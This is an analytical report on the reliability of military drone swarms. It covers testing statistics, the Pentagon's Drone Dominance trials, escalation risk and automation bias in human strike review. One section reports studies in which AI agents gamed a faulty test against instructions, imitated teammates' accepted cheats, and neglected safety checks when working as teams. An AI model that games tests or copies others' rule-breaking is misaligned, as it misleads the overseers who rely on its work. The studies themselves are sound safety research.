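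If jamming cuts contact between two parts of a swarm but not within them, both parts may take on the same tasks. Designers of computer networks often handle this problem by letting a group continue only if it contains more than half the members. In a swarm, that rule would prevent duplicate attacks, but an even split would stop the whole mission. Heavy losses would also stop it, unless the surviving drones could confirm that the missing ones were destroyed and not just out of contact.

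An intruder who takes over the command channel may gain control of every drone at once. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, set a target of less than one such takeover per billion flight hours, which is 100 times stricter than their target for the uncontrolled crash of one drone. Their design encrypts messages and checks who sent them. This blocks outsiders, but not someone who has a genuine operator's account or who can tamper with an update before the manufacturer approves it. Armies also regularly lose drones over enemy territory, and the unencrypted code in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage shows how much a captured drone can reveal.

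### Failures that come from interaction

A swarm can fail even when every drone does what its designers intended. Suppose designers program each drone to help search wherever another drone has slowed down, because a slow drone has probably found something. One drone slows down in a headwind. Two others join it and slow down to search, which attracts four more, and soon most of the swarm is over an empty field. Testing one drone alone would never show this problem.

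This makes swarms difficult to check in advance. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a group of specialists in robotics and software verification concluded that assuring the safety of autonomous systems is still an unsolved problem. The paper lists groups of robots that adapt or reconfigure themselves as a particular challenge. Wood and colleagues add that people may find a swarm's "reasoning" completely alien, which would make it hard to supervise during an attack or reconstruct afterwards.

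Two studies from November 2026 measured how groups of AI agents go wrong. The agents were language models doing office and programming work, not drones.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and would fail correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. One OpenAI model broke this rule 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. Among agents that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

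Catching the cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations: acceptance works as a kind of permission, and the record shows other agents a method that passes the test. Agents could still see that method in the record when the cheat had been rejected.

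Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

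Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was writing software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases while keeping costs below a level that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the software than when one agent did. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams did only 3 points worse on safety, so a good result on one task did not predict a good result on the other.

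In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients, and try to fix it. Those three differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Each programmer looked after one part, and nobody took charge of the whole program. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to fix any part of the program. The study tested only Claude models, and this explanation fitted the news task less well.

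These results don't apply directly to a cheap drone's recognition model, which doesn't read and copy its teammates' work. They are more relevant to the language models that turn commanders' orders into plans. If several agents shared that planning, one might stretch a rule, using another's accepted plan as a precedent, or each might rely on another to have checked the target list. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this on drones.

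### Could opposing swarms escalate too fast to stop?

Interactions between swarms are harder to control when one of the swarms belongs to an enemy. Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which a mistaken shot triggers an automatic reply, the reply triggers another, and people understand what is happening only after a battle has begun. They often compare it with the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour.

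How fast two swarms could escalate depends mostly on what triggers a reply. Suppose two forces are two kilometres apart and each answers with twice as many drones as the other side last sent. If their software reacts to a launch within five seconds, a single mistaken launch leads to a wave of 64 drones after 30 seconds. If each side instead waits until a drone hits something, every exchange takes at least 80 seconds at 90 kilometres an hour. A wave of 64 then takes at least eight minutes, which gives an officer a fair chance of stopping the escalation. Drones take time to reach their targets, unlike orders to trade shares, so a rule against replying to launches alone would remove much of the danger. However, the side that waits may lose drones, or people, to the opening attack.

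*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) reports that in a wargame by RAND, an American think tank, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single game, and people had to imagine how the machines would behave, so it shows that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

Other wargames suggest the opposite. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that players responded less aggressively to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. President Trump's response was consistent with this finding when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019. He said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

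This is good evidence that cheap, uncrewed machines give leaders room for restraint. But Trump had hours to decide, and the players in Lin-Greenberg's games could also choose their response, so neither case is much evidence about forces that already let software decide whether to respond. The danger is greatest in a crisis between countries still at peace. A mistaken launch in Ukraine may kill people, but it can't start a war because the two armies already attack each other every day.

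### A swarm designed to keep working after a fault

The August 2026 design by Giacomossi and colleagues, for drones that search for missing people, is meant to keep one drone's fault from affecting the whole swarm. Engineers call such a system fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working, perhaps less well, after something breaks.

Each drone has a separate hardware safety monitor that the swarm software cannot override. The monitor rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communications as normal, degraded or failed. It also enforces fixed rules: the drone lands if its satellite position becomes too uncertain, and returns to base if it loses contact with the swarm.

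The drone then sends its ratings to the others. In an auction for tasks, a drone with a weak motor makes the worst possible bid for any job that needs agility, so it never wins one, but it can still win the job of relaying messages. In the paper's worked example, a motor loses 40 percent of its thrust. The monitor detects the fault within 50 milliseconds and limits the drone's speed within 100, and the other drones begin taking over its search area within half a second.

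The design aims for less than one uncontrolled crash per drone in 10 million flight hours. The calculation is short:

crash rate ≈ flight computer's failure rate × (1 − coverage) + monitor's own failure rate

Coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches. The paper assumes that the flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor once in 100 million. To meet the target, 10⁻⁴ × (1 − coverage) + 10⁻⁸ must be less than 10⁻⁷, so coverage must be above 0.9991. The monitor must therefore miss fewer than nine in every 10,000 dangerous faults. If the flight computer failed ten times as often, the monitor would have to miss fewer than one in 10,000.

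Nobody has yet shown that a real monitor achieves this. The paper contains no flight tests and states that engineers would have to check the figure by deliberately introducing faults. The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the drone's mission computer fail independently, but in a real drone they might share a power supply or a clock. If one flight-computer failure in 1,000 came from a power fault that also disabled the monitor, coverage could not exceed 0.999 even if the monitor were otherwise perfect, and the design would miss its target.

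Giacomossi and colleagues also acknowledge that verifying how the swarm will replan after losing a drone is an open research problem. The monitor can keep a bad plan from causing a crash, but it cannot fix the plan.

The design doesn't address mis-engagement, since search drones don't attack anything. Its monitor checks motors, batteries, satellite reception and radio links, all of which could be normal in an armed drone diving on a bus. The extra hardware makes the design unsuitable for small drones, and it is meant for aircraft of more than 10 kilograms. A Shahed is big enough to carry such equipment, but a typical FPV drone is not.

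### Safeguards and their costs

The simplest safeguards for an armed swarm limit where and for how long it may attack. A drone allowed to search within three kilometres of a point covers nine times the area of one limited to one kilometre. If civilian vehicles are spread evenly, it will pass about nine times as many of them, and could mistake any of them for a target. A time limit also reduces the number of vehicles a drone passes, as well as the risk that a lawful target stops being one before the drone arrives. But these limits let mobile targets get away. A rocket launcher that drives off after firing may be outside a one-kilometre circle within two minutes.

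Recalling a swarm depends on a working link and on the operator. The Melbourne pilot's first command to hold position did nothing because the pilot had not selected any drones. A second command five seconds later reached all the drones still connected, but most of them ended up in the harbour.

Designers can reverse the arrangement, so that permission to attack expires unless the operator keeps renewing it. A drone that loses contact then stops by default. But this also means that an enemy can stop an attack simply by jamming the renewals, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want terminal guidance. No setting avoids this trade-off, and the choices for a drone that has lost its link are all imperfect:

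| What the drone does | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | Ends the attack and saves the drone | Needs fuel and a reliable position, and brings explosives back towards friendly troops |
| Lands | Ends the attack quickly | Leaves explosives on the ground, where civilians or the enemy may find them |
| Waits | Gives the link time to recover | Uses up the battery and may block other drones |
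| Continues the attack | Jamming doesn't save the target | Nobody can call it off |

People use "fail-safe" for opposite responses to a broken link. Giacomossi and colleagues treat flying home as the safe response. Wood and colleagues describe weapons that switch to autonomy when the link fails, as "a fail-safe to ensure missions may still be accomplished". One jammer could switch a whole group of such weapons from human to software control at the same moment.

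Stopping can be dangerous too. Reuters reported that in a July 2025 US Navy test, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Two months earlier, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats, which rejected their instructions and idled in the water. They became a possible hazard to other vessels, and crews worked overnight to tow them ashore, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In Orlando, after the collisions, the pilot judged it safer to let the remaining drones finish their show than to pause it, and they landed without further trouble.

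None of these measures removes a shared flaw. An army could install different recognition models in different drones. If half of the 100 drones used one model and the other half used another, and each model had an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a mission, the chance of 100 wrongful attacks would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But the chance of 50 wrongful attacks would be about 1 in 50, so accidents would be smaller but more frequent. The army would also have to pay for two models and test both.

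Even if a swarm uses two different recognition models, they might not fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 separately written versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem. Over a million test cases, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Two recognition models trained on similar pictures may well share weaknesses too.

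An army can also send a few drones first and check what they hit. If ten of the 100 go ahead and a shared flaw sends them to the wrong targets, the other 90 can stay on the ground. The Melbourne operator adopted a mild version of this after its accident, with single-drone flights to measure the wind and several points at which the crew can stop a launch. In combat, the delay gives defenders time to reload and mobile targets time to leave. An attack in small groups is also much less likely to overwhelm a defence.

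## What tests and combat records show about reliability

Sending ten drones ahead of the other 90 is a weak test of reliability. Even if all ten strike the right targets, the true error rate could be as high as 26 percent. At that rate, all ten would still strike the right targets about one time in 20.

### How many clean tests are enough

If a drone goes wrong on a share p of its flights, and each flight is independent of the others, the chance of n flights without an error is (1 − p)^n. When a test produces no errors, statisticians commonly use the error rate that would bring this chance down to 5 percent as a 95 percent upper limit on the drone's error rate. For a few dozen flights or more, this limit is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

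An army that wants to show fewer than one error in 1,000 flights needs about 3,000 flights without an error. If one error occurs, it needs about 4,700 flights. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 small attack drones. If each flew once with an error rate of one in 1,000, there would be about 200 errors.

| Flights without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors in 200,000 flights at that limit |
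|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

The true number of errors may be far lower than the last column shows, but a buyer who has seen only 300 error-free flights cannot statistically rule out close to 2,000 errors.

The same arithmetic applies to crashes and wrongful attacks. Any flight can reveal a crash, but a test for wrongful attacks must include things the drone should not hit. If a drone crosses an empty range and flies into a net 3,000 times, the flights show that it reliably reaches the net, but not whether it would avoid the wrong targets. The arithmetic also requires flights to be independent, and flights by 100 drones that share one recognition model are not independent.

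### Why the evidence goes out of date

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the test count to zero. Engineers can rerun old tests on the new version, and if they changed only the battery display, most of the earlier evidence still holds. But retraining a recognition model can change its response to every picture, so a model that has learned to recognise snow-covered tanks may have become worse at recognising vans.

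Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who speaks for the testing side of the Drone Dominance Program, told manufacturers that battlefield feedback changes the requirements for drones about every 45 days, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II*. Completing 3,000 flights per model in that time would require about 67 flights a day for each model.

The Pentagon allowed some Chinese components in the first Drone Dominance trial but ruled out Chinese motors and batteries for the second. A manufacturer that entered the same airframe in both trials may therefore have flown it with different motors and batteries the second time.

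Enemies also look for what makes a drone fail and do more of it. Ukraine's long-range FP-1 drone went through a "long and steep decline" in effectiveness before its manufacturer saw signs of recovery, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. Testing can't predict such a decline, because defenders may not have developed their next countermeasure yet.

Low prices make each test flight cheaper but testing harder to justify. If each test destroys a $5,000 drone, 3,000 tests cost $15 million, which is little for a fleet of 200,000 identical drones. But the Pentagon is buying many designs, and the eleventh-place supplier in the first trial qualified for an order of only 1,500 drones. Testing that design properly would destroy 3,000 drones, twice the size of the order. Testers can save money by reusing drones without warheads or by running recognition software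 on recorded video. Recorded video works well for finding trucks that the software mislabels, but it can't show what a drone does when its link fails halfway through a dive.

### The first Drone Dominance trial

The first trial began on 17 February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, with about 25 manufacturers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that military operators had two hours of training on each drone, then had to find and attack a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several in the air together. Each team used ten drones. The operators then searched for targets among buildings, within about five kilometres. In an optional third test, the manufacturers' own pilots could earn extra points by using live warheads.

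By that account, about 100 military personnel took part, while Travis Metz, who leads the programme, spoke of roughly 60 operators. The larger figure may include people who didn't fly. Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that Metz also said they flew about 800 sorties, or some 32 per manufacturer. A drone that made no errors in 32 flights could still have an error rate of 9 percent.

The trial's organisers did not test the drones' resistance to jamming or other counter-drone weapons. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes the long-distance mission as taking place "in a non-jamming environment". The optional night strike did not count towards the ranking.

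DIU, which helps run the programme, later said that only 24 percent of the drones had reached 10 kilometres. One likely reason, which Metz mentioned, is that Georgia's pine trees weakened the radio signals. The winning Shrike drone avoided the problem by trailing a 20-kilometre optical fibre. Many of the other successful attack runs used some form of terminal guidance.

The Pentagon chose 11 suppliers from a public leaderboard. The Shrike scored 99.3 points and the runner-up, the Neros Archer, scored 87.5. These scores combined mission performance with operators' opinions and the company's readiness to manufacture, so they aren't hit rates. According to Metz, operators' answers about whether they would take the drone into battle correlated with all the other results. The answers therefore conveniently summarize how the drones performed at Fort Benning, but an operator who has never flown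 a drone under jamming can't know how it will perform when jammed.

The trial also tested different aircraft from those that troops will receive. Roblin (2026) found in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that by 25 August the suppliers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's order tracker. All the drones delivered by three of the companies, including the winner, were still awaiting inspection. Roblin suggests that the reason is either faulty components or paperwork. Until inspectors finish, the trial scores are weak evidence of those drones' reliability.

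### The second trial

The organisers designed the second trial to be much harder. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes plans for continuous jamming of radio links and satellite navigation, moving targets, and missions by day and night. Operators were to get four days of training instead of two hours. The War Department says 49 companies entered 79 drone designs in a qualifying round in June. The main event followed at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer.

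According to the DIU results that Harper reports, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, and each of the 11 types that DIU evaluated at long distance "made it to 15 km". DIU compared this with the 24 percent from the first trial, but that figure is a share of drones, while the later one is a count of designs, and a design might qualify if a single example got that far. The improvement is probably real, since the drones flew farther in a trial meant to be more hostile, but nobody can calculate its size from these numbers.

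DIU has not published the share of drones that hit their targets or how many it lost to jamming. The strength of the jamming is also unclear. Burkardt had warned manufacturers in the spring that American test ranges face tight limits on radio emissions, and that the aviation and communications regulators are slow to grant permission. Companies have the same difficulty in their own testing. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most commercial firms can't get access to ranges that resemble field conditions.

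The manufacturers have said more, but have given no numbers. Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-distance category, said its drones "proved their operational reliability under heavily contested conditions" (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*). Neros, which won the category for fighting at close quarters, said its drone has terminal guidance. The Pentagon ordered 8,000 drones from Perennial and 14,000 from Neros.

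If the 23 types shared the sorties evenly, each flew about 81. Even if Neros's drone made no wrongful attacks in 81 flights, the upper limit on its rate of wrongful attacks would still be 3.7 percent, or about 500 wrongful attacks if the army used all 14,000 drones. This is not a forecast. The Pentagon may have better evidence that it hasn't released, but the published trial is much too small to support a claim about rare errors.

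What counts as a hit also varies between events. At a separate Army contest in February 2026, two-person teams used one drone to pick the most important targets from an array of plywood vehicles, then flew a second drone into a net. The contest's director explained in Wright (2026), *Media Roundtable with Col. Nicholas Ryan*, that reaching the net counted as a hit. This contest didn't include jamming either. It was meant to find good operators, so its results are not a fair measure of the drones.

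### Four drones out of 42

A count of missed targets leaves out failures that happen before take-off. In September 2025, part of the 82nd Airborne Division held an eight-day exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. Lieutenant Colonel Mat Scott wanted 42 drones in the air at once but got four, according to DroneXL, a drone news site.

The drones mostly worked, but each battery lasted 28 or 29 minutes and took two and a half hours to recharge. Keeping one drone in the air continuously therefore takes more than six batteries, and keeping 42 in the air takes over 260. The regiment had expected 20 double-charging batteries to be enough. Its generators supplied power unsteadily after each move, and the drones' ground stations interfered with one another unless soldiers placed them more than 35 feet apart. A company that tests its drone alone could miss this interference.

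The four drones were still very useful. A team of 18 soldiers used them to find targets for 44 percent of the 2,692 mortar rounds the unit fired. Scott credited the team with 241 enemy casualties and 16 destroyed or disabled armoured vehicles, all in simulated combat. The drones also found 399 targets that the unit didn't attack because it couldn't process the reports fast enough. With all 42 drones flying, that backlog would presumably have been far larger.

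All these figures come from the unit's own commander. They show that a few drones supplied a large part of the unit's targeting, but they don't include how many of the reported targets were false. DroneXL's conclusion that "the targeting works" therefore goes further than the published figures.

### Crashes in tests

Before the Drone Dominance trials, DIU tested two American attack drones under jamming at a range near Fairbanks, Alaska, in June 2025. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) is an eyewitness account of the tests. AV's Red Dragon repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and eventually flew into a hill. Dragoon's Sender flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. Both drones were striking closer to their targets by the end of the four days. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project for DIU, said it was too early to tell how much of the poor performance was due to jamming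 and how much to software bugs.

The US Navy's drone boats had accidents even outside combat. Before the collision off California in July 2025, a BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, but was rescued and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from human error and software failure, including failed communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software directing them. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

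Anduril supplied the software for the 30 boats that idled in the water that May. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action, four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the configuration immediately. They also accused the company's representatives of misguiding the military. In its published response, Anduril said boats had to be towed back to shore because of a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed.

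Anduril's aircraft have crashed too. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that during Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025, one of the company's Altius drones nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and another spiralled down soon afterwards. In January 2025, a Ghost X, Anduril's small reconnaissance helicopter, spun out of control near soldiers in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed.

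Anduril called these isolated examples among hundreds of tests. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company's fuller reply, in which it admitted "we do fail … a lot". Anduril argued that crashes are an essential part of fast development and that reporters had picked out a few of the thousands of tests it runs each year. It also said that one army brigade had flown Ghost X on nearly 400 sorties and performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it.

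Anduril's reply is reasonable but incomplete. Two crashes would be alarming in 20 flights but might be a good result for a new aircraft in 2,000. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed, and Anduril said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results. The "300 percent" figure is also hard to assess because Anduril didn't explain what it measured.

In September 2026, Taiwan's new Altius-600M drones hit every target in live-fire tests at sea, according to OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026), an AI-written summary on the organisation's incident monitor. The result is hard to interpret because the summary doesn't give the number of shots. If there were ten, the drone's true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and if there were five, 45 percent.

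### Hit rates in combat

Combat is more realistic than testing on a range, but nobody controls the conditions or keeps complete records. In the best-known comparison, from CSIS, 10–20 percent of strikes succeeded without autonomous navigation and 70–80 percent succeeded with it. People usually still picked the targets, so the higher figure is not evidence that software chooses targets well.

Anduril says that intense jamming early in the war left many drones in Ukraine with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. The company had a motive to say so, because it was explaining why its own drones had struggled, but its estimate is close to the lower figure CSIS reported and gives that figure some support.

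The higher figure is harder to check, and it depends heavily on which drones are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with terminal guidance. Jamming, bad weather and gunfire stop 60 of them before they get near a target. The software locks on for the other 40, and 30 hit. The manufacturer can accurately advertise a success rate of 75 percent by counting only the drones that locked on, while the unit's commander, counting every launch, accurately sees 30 percent. Crews may also save drones with terminal guidance for clear days or easy targets, and skilled units may get them first. Either would make the technology look more effective than it is. A fair comparison would randomly assign drones with and without terminal guidance to similar crews and count every launch.

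Ukrainian forces have widely adopted AI terminal guidance since CSIS reported those rates. Trench Art describes it spreading to small quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, and considers the jamming problem largely solved. Soldiers would be unlikely to keep using guidance that made their drones worse, so its wide use is evidence in its favour, but doesn't establish a hit rate. Auterion's chief executive has claimed 6,000 autonomous strikes, but a hit rate can't be calculated from that figure without the number of launches.

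Comparisons of terminal guidance with other methods often leave out fibre-optic control. Vitaliy Goncharuk, former chair of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI-based ones. The Shrike's win at Fort Benning only loosely fits this view, because nobody there was trying to jam or shoot down the competing drones. A fibre can also snag, and it prevents a drone from circling back for a second attempt. No published trial has compared fibre, terminal guidance and ordinary radio control on the same targets.

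### The missing figures on wrongful strikes

Like most published figures, the Drone Dominance results leave out attacks on the wrong target. The public evidence on such attacks consists only of individual cases, such as the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

Secrecy is one reason public evidence about reliability in combat is limited. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss Anduril's drones with Reuters because Ukrainian law restricts information about how well weapons work. A one-way drone also destroys its own camera, and if jamming has cut the video link, the crew may have no pictures of what it struck.

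Test organisers could put buses, ambulances and farm vehicles among the targets and publish how many the drones attacked, without revealing much that an enemy could use. If drones pass ten civilian vehicles on each of 300 flights and attack none, testers have 3,000 clean encounters and can claim an error rate below one in 1,000 for each vehicle. They would need many different vehicles, because using the same ten vans on every flight would test only those ten vans. In a town where a drone passes 50 vehicles on each flight, one error per 1,000 vehicles would still mean a wrongful attack on about 5 percent of flights.

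### The Pentagon's testing office

DIU runs the Drone Dominance trials jointly with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. DIU also promotes the programme, so the public learns the results mainly from an organisation that wants the programme to succeed.

In 1983 Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to report on weapons independently of the people who buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work duplicated testing elsewhere in the department and said the change would save more than $300 million a year.

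An outside test office duplicates some of the work of the armed services' own test organisations. But those organisations belong to the services that will use the weapons, and an outside office matters most when a buyer is in a hurry. Drone programmes also create more to check than older weapons did. A fighter jet may go through one long series of operational tests, while the second Drone Dominance trial alone had 23 designs, each of which could change within weeks. An office of 46 people that also covers every other major weapon could examine only a few of those designs closely.

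### Learning by fielding early

Many people in the programme think waiting for thorough tests would be the bigger mistake. Burkardt said they "were happy to get the 60 percent solution to figure out the rest later." Anduril cites a similar view, that an 85 percent solution in soldiers' hands is better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

At a hearing in March 2026, officials said they would review the drones for modifications every six months. Deltek's *Defense Wants To Dominate Drones But Faces A Thin Industrial Base* (2026) reports that Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Richard Blumenthal, who had visited manufacturers in Ukraine that modified drones constantly, called six months too slow. Owen West, who now directs DIU, replied that the programme intended to speed up by its second or third competition.

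Experience in Ukraine supports the argument for early fielding. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the original Ghost drone did badly there because Anduril had misjudged both the terrain and the Russian jamming. According to the company, its engineers then worked beside Ukrainian units and redesigned the aircraft, which later passed US government tests under jamming. Tests at a range where the law restricts jamming might never have exposed the fault. Early fielding also produces more evidence than any trial can. If soldiers used 14,000 drones and someone recorded what each one hit, the records would be enough to measure fairly rare errors.

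Larger numbers and combat experience compensate for mission failure much better than for mis-engagement, in which a drone attacks the wrong target. An army can make up for misses by launching more drones, but software that is right about what it attacks only 60 percent of the time would be indefensible almost anywhere civilians live. Soldiers also find out quickly when a drone misses a tank, and they have good reason to report it to the manufacturer. When a drone hits the wrong van behind enemy lines, the crew may record it as a success, and the manufacturer then either learns nothing or wrongly concludes that the software was right.

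Armies could field these weapons early and still limit this danger. They could start with terminal guidance on targets that people have picked, or let drones choose their own targets only where civilians are very unlikely to be, such as in attacks on ships far from port. They could then relax the limits as clean records build up. This depends on units keeping and sharing those records. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that, although the war in Ukraine has produced a lot of evidence, learning from it across countries remains "largely unstructured and fragmented".

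## Whether a person approving strikes can catch mistakes

Software that picks the wrong target can still be fairly safe if a person catches the error before the drone attacks. Armies usually answer worries about AI triage by saying that the software only recommends and a person approves. But the person approving a strike may have little information besides the recommendation.

### What a reviewer needs

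A reviewer needs information that did not come from the software. If the screen shows a cropped image and the label "troop carrier", the reviewer can reject an obvious mistake, but an image that the model misclassified may also mislead a person, especially one who has seen the label. Video from another angle or a call to a unit near the target is a better check. Comparing a target with the database it came from doesn't help, because the same error will be in both.

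The reviewer also needs enough time, and enough training to know when the software is unreliable. Maven's accuracy was below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. A reviewer who doesn't know that will trust it as much in those conditions as in clear weather.

In March 2003, before the current AI systems existed, a person approved a Patriot missile shot with almost no means of telling that it was wrong. The American battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the Patriot system classified the jet as an incoming missile. Britain's defence ministry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment had not arrived, and their training had focused more on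 recognising generic threats than on identifying false alarms.

Reviewers must also be free to refuse a strike. If commanders expect a certain number of strikes a day, they may soon replace an officer who keeps turning targets down. The refusal also has to reach the weapon, which it can't if jamming has cut the link before the officer notices the mistake.

In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trial, commanders refused to let drones attack white pickups. The trucks were outside the operation area, so the commanders had a reason to refuse that didn't depend on the drones' labels, and no enemy was attacking while they decided. A person who had to rely on the labels while under attack would be in a much worse position to catch a mistake.

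### How long checking takes

If a proper check takes 10 minutes, one officer can do six an hour. If the software makes 60 recommendations an hour, 54 can't get a proper check. The officer could refuse those 54, approve them unseen, or give all 60 targets one minute each. The last option is tempting because the records will then show that a person reviewed every target.

The army could instead assign ten reviewers, or raise the software's threshold so that it recommends fewer targets. A single reviewer could also check six of the 60 at random. If six of the 60 are wrong, the reviewer has about a 48 percent chance of finding at least one of them, and a 93 percent chance over four such hours. This won't save most of the people at the wrong targets, but it can give a commander reason to stop using the software.

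The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that Ukraine's Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and asks at what point human validation becomes a fiction. If each check took 10 minutes, 12,000 checks would take 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 50 people. A large army can find 50 people, and it only has to check the targets it plans to attack, so volume alone does not make proper review impossible. Giving the reviewers fresh video of each target may be harder, because that requires a drone overhead.

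### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Psychologists first studied this tendency, called automation bias, closely in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the problems it missed, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

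Professionals did no better in a related 1998 experiment with 25 airline pilots. The simulator displayed a false engine-fire warning that the other instruments did not support, and every pilot who encountered it shut down the engine. About two-thirds of them later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

Newer experiments more closely resemble decisions about killing. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, briefly showed more than 550 people aerial images marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. The participants then had to identify one of the images from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases in one experiment and 67 percent in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent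 to about 50 percent. The participants were volunteers, mostly students, and had no video to review. Someone who only partly remembers an image has some reason to defer to advice, so the results apply more to reviewers who get a quick glance than to those who can look again.

Knowing a little about AI may make people worse at catching its mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with slightly more were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared people who already differed in their experience of AI, so it doesn't prove that a short training course would cause overtrust, but armies should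 test whether a course has that effect before relying on it.

Rare errors are also harder to spot. In a 2005 laboratory study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If people approving strikes behave similarly, making the software more accurate will lead them to catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

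Better software can still be worth having. Suppose one system is wrong about half its targets and reviewers miss 7 percent of the errors, so 3.5 wrong targets get through for every 100 reviewed. If another system is wrong about 1 percent and reviewers miss 30 percent of those errors, only 0.3 get through. But that improvement comes mostly from the software, and the army has less protection if the software suddenly gets worse.

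### How many drones one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of vehicles one person can handle with a formula called fan-out:

vehicles per person ≈ (time a vehicle can work unattended ÷ time it then needs from the operator) + 1

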